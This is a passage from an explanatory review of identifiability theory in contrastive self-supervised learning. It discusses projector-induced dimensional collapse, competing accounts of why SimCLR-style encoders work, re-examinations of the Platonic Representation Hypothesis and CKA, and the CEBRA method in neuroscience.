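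Experiments suggest that some of the dimensional collapse caused by the loss happens in the projector instead of the representation. Jing and colleagues found that the representation collapsed to fewer dimensions when they trained SimCLR without a projector, but not when they trained it with one. *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) connects this to the augmentations. A linear projector gives two views the same output only if it maps the difference between them to zero. Each linearly independent difference lowers the maximum rank of the projector's weight matrix by one, so stronger and more varied augmentations leave it with a lower rank. If the encoder confines these differences to a small subspace, the projector has fewer directions to remove and can keep a higher rank.

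Jing and colleagues used their analysis to design DirectCLR, which replaces the trained projector by sending only a fixed part of the representation to the loss. On ImageNet, it outperformed SimCLR with a trained linear projector. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other remedies: losses that force the outputs to be uncorrelated, VICReg's penalties on variance and covariance, and a penalty that keeps the encoder's weight matrices close to orthogonal. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) finds that regularising only the last layer is better than imposing orthogonality throughout the encoder, and that it reduced the collapse in networks trained without a projector.

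Reizinger and colleagues count the projector among the gaps in identifiability theory. They suggest that an explanation might start from two theorems, one by Roeder and colleagues and one for DIET, in which the identifiable representation is the layer just before a linear map and a softmax. If that linear map acts as a projector, the theorems already describe the layer that engineers keep. This explanation would cover linear projectors at most, and SimCLR's standard projector is nonlinear.

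## Do the theorems say anything about representations that models learn?

Researchers who accept the theorems disagree about how much these results help explain trained encoders. Some think the theorems explain why contrastive learning works. Others consider them a useful idealisation, think the real explanation is architectures and optimisers, or doubt that such theory matters much compared with scale.

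### The theorems as an explanation

Zimmermann and colleagues make the boldest claim, attributing the success of contrastive learning in many applications to "an implicit and approximate inversion of the data generating process" in their introduction. In their conclusion, they write more cautiously that such an inversion "could explain" why the representations are so useful. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call Theorem 4.4 "a theoretical justification for the empirically observed effectiveness" of contrastive learning with InfoNCE, subject to their assumptions.

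The best argument for this position is that it explains why engineers can train an encoder without labels and then reuse it for tasks that nobody had in mind during training. If the encoder has recovered the factors behind the data, it holds the information that any task about those factors needs. Older accounts also had problems. Besides the one based on mutual information, Zimmermann and colleagues discuss a theory that assumes hidden classes and predicts that too many negatives harm performance, because some of them share the input's class. Experiments mostly found that more negatives helped, although later work produced some evidence for the prediction.

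Zaliaduonis and colleagues distinguish an "Invariance Explanation", in which the encoder learns to ignore nuisance factors, from a "Recovery Explanation", in which it reconstructs the hidden factors. They consider recovery the more complete account and object that the invariance account doesn't specify which factors are nuisance. The content-style model does specify them, because its augmentations define the style. Zaliaduonis and colleagues also prove that distortion lowers the loss whenever some factors never change, so with ordinary augmentations, recovery would have to come partly from the design of the encoder.

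Theorem 4.4 is compatible with SimCLR's success at classifying photographs but doesn't imply it. To explain that success, four conditions would have to hold together. Every augmentation would have to preserve the class, but some crops miss the object. The minimiser would have to keep the class, but a map that wraps the content several times around a disc can lose it. The trained network would have to resemble the minimiser, but an encoder can fold the content in half and still have almost the lowest possible loss. A linear classifier would have to be able to read the class, but the theorem allows twisted representations on which it can't. The sphere theorem does better on the last point, since a rotation leaves linear classifiers intact, but its assumptions about positive pairs are much further from what crops and colour distortion do.

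### An idealisation with known gaps

Reizinger and colleagues defend identifiability theory but write that it "cannot explain SSL's empirical success" (SSL is self-supervised learning). Wieland Brendel co-authored both this paper, which takes the more modest position, and the two that claim an explanation.

They compare the state of theory and practice problem by problem. Some of their entries are:

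| Problem | Theory | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentations | Treats them as changes to hidden factors, not pixels | Engineers understand their role |
| Finite data | Almost no finite-sample analysis | Scaling laws describe the effect of dataset size |
| Diversity of data | Has a clear definition | Engineers sometimes confuse it with dataset size |
| Training time | Rough account for linear models, unconnected to identifiability | Speed of convergence differs between models |
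| Initialisation | Ignores it | Engineers know which choices work |
| New combinations of familiar parts | Some guarantees exist | Most methods generalise poorly |
| Evaluation | Specifies which factors a model learns | Mostly benchmark scores |

Theory lags behind practice in some areas, but not on data diversity. A larger dataset usually also contains more varied data, so an engineer who sees performance rise can't tell whether size or variety helped. Nonlinear ICA defines diversity separately from size, by whether the distribution of the factors changes in enough different ways.

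The case for the idealisation is that a theorem exposes hidden assumptions, even false ones. SimCLR was not designed to model anything on a sphere, but the sphere theorem showed that its loss is optimal for augmentations that change every factor by the same typical amount. Crops plainly don't do this, and AnInfoNCE was developed in response to that mismatch. Reizinger and colleagues hold their own field to a strict standard, writing that guarantees are "not valuable per se", only insofar as they describe what happens in experiments or help to develop theories that do.

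They propose extending the field into what they call Singular Identifiability Theory. The name alludes to singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, where many settings of the weights compute the same function. The new theory would start from realistic models of data, establish when and why representations converge, and help engineers design and evaluate their methods. Its main subjects would be training dynamics, the effects of finite and varied data, and the biases from architectures, augmentations, initialisation and optimisers.

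This is currently a list of research questions. Reizinger and colleagues describe it as an umbrella term for a future theory, and it contains no theorem that an experiment could contradict. Some of the questions are specific enough to answer, though. One is whether identifiability results can be proved for methods without negative pairs, and *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* has since provided such a result for Gaussian factors.

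### The architecture and the optimiser

Saunshi and colleagues argue that analyses which ignore the function class and the training algorithm "cannot adequately explain the success of contrastive learning". They base this on pairs of encoders that have nearly the same loss but very different accuracy, a difference that overfitting doesn't explain.

Their objection is to guarantees about classification. They mention the papers by Zimmermann and von Kügelgen only as related work and do not analyse them. How far the objection applies to those papers depends on the theorem. Under the assumptions of the sphere theorem, all minimisers are rotations of each other, so the architecture makes no important difference at the exact optimum. The assumptions of the content-style theorem allow more variation, because the minimisers include every smooth rearrangement of the content that keeps the outputs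 uniform. Something other than the loss must then select an arrangement that a linear classifier can use, and the architecture and the optimiser are the obvious candidates.

HaoChen and Ma build on this objection with a theory that assumes the encoder has limited capacity. An identifiability theorem could also restrict the encoder, much as nonlinear ICA restricts the mixing function, so the two approaches are less opposed than they seem. However, it is hard to state a limit that real networks obey. HaoChen and Ma can state one exactly for a linear encoder or a single convolutional layer, but not for a deep network.

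### Scale and experiment

The most sceptical position is that progress comes from larger models, more data and trial and error. Reizinger and colleagues discuss it as the main alternative to their own and associate it with a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton. The history of the field supports it. SimCLR came out of experiments, and the first theorem about its loss followed its success. A 2024 study by Morningstar and others, which Reizinger and colleagues cite, found that the choice of augmentations affects ImageNet accuracy more than the choice of self-supervised method, and that many other design choices hardly matter. If so, theorems that distinguish between losses concern a less important variable than augmentations.

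Reizinger and colleagues reply that scaling is nearing its limit, since developers have already collected most of the data on the internet. They also argue that scale can hide a failure to generalise. A model trained on more data may do better on unusual images only because the larger dataset contains images like them. They think theory would be most useful where a model has to handle cases that no dataset covers.

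The first half of this reply looks weak. They base their statement that the self-supervised learning community is moving beyond scaling on their own observations at a 2024 workshop, and models have kept improving quickly since they wrote. The second half is stronger, but it shows only that there is a problem for theory to solve, not that identifiability theory solves it. Their best example of combining theory and practice is DIET, which drops the poorly understood stop-gradients and predictor networks, has a proof of identifiability, and performs about as well as other self-supervised methods. DIET supports the case for simpler methods, but it doesn't yet show that a theorem led to a better encoder for photographs. AnInfoNCE did start from a theorem, and it lowered accuracy on ImageNet.

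Scale helps an encoder get closer to the minimum of its loss, but an encoder at that minimum sometimes lacks information that a task requires. If the colours in every pair are redrawn at random, the representation can retain less information about colour as the loss falls, however many images there are. An engineer who needs colour has to change how the pairs are made. This argument doesn't depend on forecasts, because it follows from the half of the content-style theorem that still holds when the loss is slightly above its minimum.

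### Predictions that separate the accounts

Many of the results cited in favour of the theorems fit the rival accounts equally well. Colour distortion removes hue from the representation, as the content-style theorem predicts, but the view that contrastive learning produces invariance predicts this too. In Zaliaduonis and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the full set of augmentations gave every architecture its highest accuracy. They read this as a sign that more varied pairs allow better recovery, but one would expect the same result if stronger augmentations simply removed more shortcuts.

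A sharper test is whether a loss works better when its assumptions match the data. In Zimmermann and colleagues' pedestrian outlines, the changes between video frames fit a Laplace distribution better than a Gaussian. With frames 0.15 seconds apart, the researchers compared two contrastive losses and SlowVAE, a model that learns by reconstructing its input. The results with unbounded outputs were:

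| Method | Assumed change between frames | Mean correlation coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Laplace | 0.79 |
| SlowVAE | Laplace | 0.80 |
| Contrastive | Gaussian | 0.60 |

Two different methods that share the right assumption did equally well, and the contrastive loss with the wrong assumption did much worse. Neither the invariance account nor the mutual information account predicts this. The theorem doesn't strictly predict it either, because it requires a bounded latent space and uniformly distributed factors, but the result is in the direction the theorem suggests. The data were simple outlines of pedestrians, which are very different from ordinary photographs.

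The sphere theorem also predicts that the encoder keeps factors that differ between the two views, as long as they differ in the way the theorem assumes. This contradicts a simple version of the invariance account. Zimmermann and colleagues' simulations confirmed the prediction, but nobody can run the same test on photographs, because their factors are unknown.

Besides invariance, the content-style theorem predicts what the encoder keeps, and this prediction did poorly when the augmentations were operations on pixels. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' rendered scenes, rotating the image by a multiple of 90 degrees doesn't change the object's class, so the encoder should keep the class. Yet with this augmentation, a linear classifier recovered the class from the encoder's output with an accuracy of only 0.33, where chance is 0.14. Adding colour distortion raised the accuracy to 0.59. When the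 researchers changed the corresponding hidden factors directly, as the model assumes, accuracy was 1.00 in both cases, so the prediction held there, at least for the class.

ImageNet accuracy is limited evidence on this question because, as Reizinger and colleagues point out, it can only refute claims about factors that affect the class.

On any reading, the theorems don't explain why trained encoders lay out content almost linearly, why features appear one at a time during training, or why the layer before the projector works better than the projector's output. BYOL and SimSiam, which use no negative pairs, have no identifiability guarantee, yet representations from contrastive and non-contrastive methods are often highly similar. Reizinger and colleagues take this similarity as a hint that some non-contrastive methods are identifiable too. It could equally mean that the data, augmentations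 and architecture determine the representation, and that the contrastive loss covered by the theorems matters less than its defenders think.

### Agreement between separately trained models

If a loss has essentially one minimiser, separate training runs should learn matching representations. Similarity between models is therefore a natural test, and it doesn't require knowing the true factors.

Roeder and colleagues proved that two softmax models with identical predictions have linearly related representations, and supported this with experiments on simulated and real data, including pretrained GPT-2 language models of different sizes. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to models of different sizes, because their predictions aren't identical. Nielsen and colleagues showed that even nearly identical predictions don't guarantee similar representations. The similarity found in experiments must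 therefore come partly from how networks learn.

Similarity is also far from universal. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) measured how similar many pairs of vision models were on one dataset and again on another, then correlated the two sets of scores. A high correlation means that models that are alike on one dataset are also alike on the other. The training objective strongly influences how consistent the scores are. In the part of their results that Reizinger and colleagues reproduce, many self-supervised models trained on ImageNet closely resemble each other, while those based on vision transformers are less similar.

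*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as vision models and language models grow, they measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways. It treats images X and text Y as products of the same world Z, and conjectures that models trained on either one will converge to similar representations of Z. If that were right, and the common representation contained the true factors, something like identifiability would hold far outside the conditions of any theorem.

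Their main evidence came from 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, a vision model finds the 10 most similar images and a language model finds the 10 most similar captions. The score is the average overlap between the two sets. Better language models overlapped more with vision models. Four papers from 2026 have since re-examined this result.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even for unrelated representations. One of these is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' tables of inner products between all items. For d independent random features of equal variance and n items, linear CKA is about d/(n + d), so two models that each output 1,024 random numbers per item would score about 0.5 on 1,024 items. Researchers also often report the best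 match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption belongs to which image and recomputing the scores. After the correction, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

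Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that the agreement on neighbours is fine-grained. Among 1,024 items, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may be whatever other vehicles the collection contains, and both models will pick them. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model can find a caption about the same make. For one pair of models, the overlap fell from 13.5% with 1,024 items to 0.8% with 15 million. The overlap between models of the same kind, such as two vision models, stayed stable under the same test. Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text share broad categories but differ in the detail.

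Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the two papers disagree partly because they measure different things. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a collection of 15 million than in one of 1,024, so at least part of the drop in overlap reflects the finer scale. If the number of neighbours grows with the collection, the overlap stays nearly constant, as Koepke and colleagues had also found. Shi and colleagues also object to the correction for the best pair of layers. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend of CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict this change from each model's own features, without comparing any models. When they fixed the layer in advance, the trend kept its original sign. They regard convergence of the overall geometry as an open question.

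*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also compares models using spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the items. Different models' trees share more links than expected by chance, but this mostly repeats what neighbour overlap had already shown and adds little evidence that the models agree on overall structure. Every such tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links were of this kind.

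### Why agreement does not show recovery

Suppose two encoders have both recovered the true factors up to some ambiguity. How similar they should look depends on the ambiguity:

| Setting | How two exact minimisers can differ | Linear CKA between them |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, factors on a sphere | Rotation or reflection | 1 |
| Alignment plus entropy, one content variable | Reflection | 1 |
| Softmax models with equal predictions | Invertible linear map | Can be far below 1 |
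| Alignment plus entropy, several content variables | Nonlinear function, possibly with folds | Can be far below 1 |

An example for the third row is a set of ten independent features with equal variance, one of which is then multiplied by 10. The original and rescaled sets are linear functions of each other, so they contain the same information, but their CKA is only 0.34. A low CKA is therefore evidence against recovery only if the theorem guarantees more than recovery up to a linear map.

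Shi and colleagues prove, for a simple model with finitely many items, that learners trained with two contrastive losses agree on the order of all distances but disagree on their sizes. This happens because both learn the same relation between items but express it through different increasing functions. With InfoNCE, the best similarity is the logarithm of how many times more likely a view is to appear as a partner than as a random draw, up to a term that doesn't affect the ranking. With the spectral contrastive loss, which HaoChen and others introduced in 2021, the best similarity is the ratio itself. Ratios of 1, 2 and 8 become 0, 0.7 and 2.1 with InfoNCE and stay 1, 2 and 8 with the spectral loss. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the main predictions held in the simple model, but several failed for trained networks that don't meet its assumptions.

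High similarity is even harder to interpret, because two models can agree for reasons unrelated to the true factors, such as a shared shortcut. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' three runs with large crops agreed on the background hue, and nobody could have told from this that most of the information about the object's class was missing.

Models may also have similar representations because they share an architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Training made the models less alike, and the similarity between the untrained models can't come from having learned the structure of the world.

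The comparison may also be too lenient. If two models each have at least 1,000 outputs and a researcher compares them on 1,000 items, a linear map will normally turn one set of representations into the other exactly, whatever the models have learned. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the general point that a claim of convergence has no definite content until someone states which differences count and on which inputs. Identifiability theorems do at least state which differences count.

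In Nelson and colleagues' terms, agreement is evidence of statistical identifiability but not of structural identifiability. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the hypothesis may mistake spurious correlation for representation, and suggests looking at how a model uses its representations to perform a task. To show recovery, a researcher needs a system whose factors are known independently, such as a renderer or an optical bench.

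### A use in neuroscience

Reizinger and colleagues note that scientists already use identifiable models in fields including genomics, climate science and the study of ant colonies. Scientists often care more than engineers do about whether a representation is unique, because they want to interpret it.

A well-known example is CEBRA, a method for analysing recordings of many neurons at once, introduced in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2023). CEBRA trains an encoder with a form of InfoNCE. The researcher chooses whether to form positive pairs from moments that are similar in time or in behaviour, for example two moments when a rat was at nearly the same place on a track. Identifiability matters because neuroscientists want to compare sessions and animals. If each run could return an arbitrary distortion of the same underlying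 activity, a difference between two rats' embeddings would not show that their neural activity differed. If runs differ only by a linear map, linear regression can align them.

To check this, the researchers compared the learned representation with the known hidden variables in simulated recordings. For real recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, they fitted linear regressions between the representations from different runs and different rats, and found that the representations were highly consistent. They could also decode the rat's position from the representation.

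Only the simulations test recovery directly, because nobody knows the true hidden variables behind the real recordings. Consistency between rats can result from how the pairs were chosen. If position determines the pairs for every rat, training pushes every encoder to arrange neural activity by position. Pairs chosen by time alone provide a stronger test, because the encoder is then given no position data.
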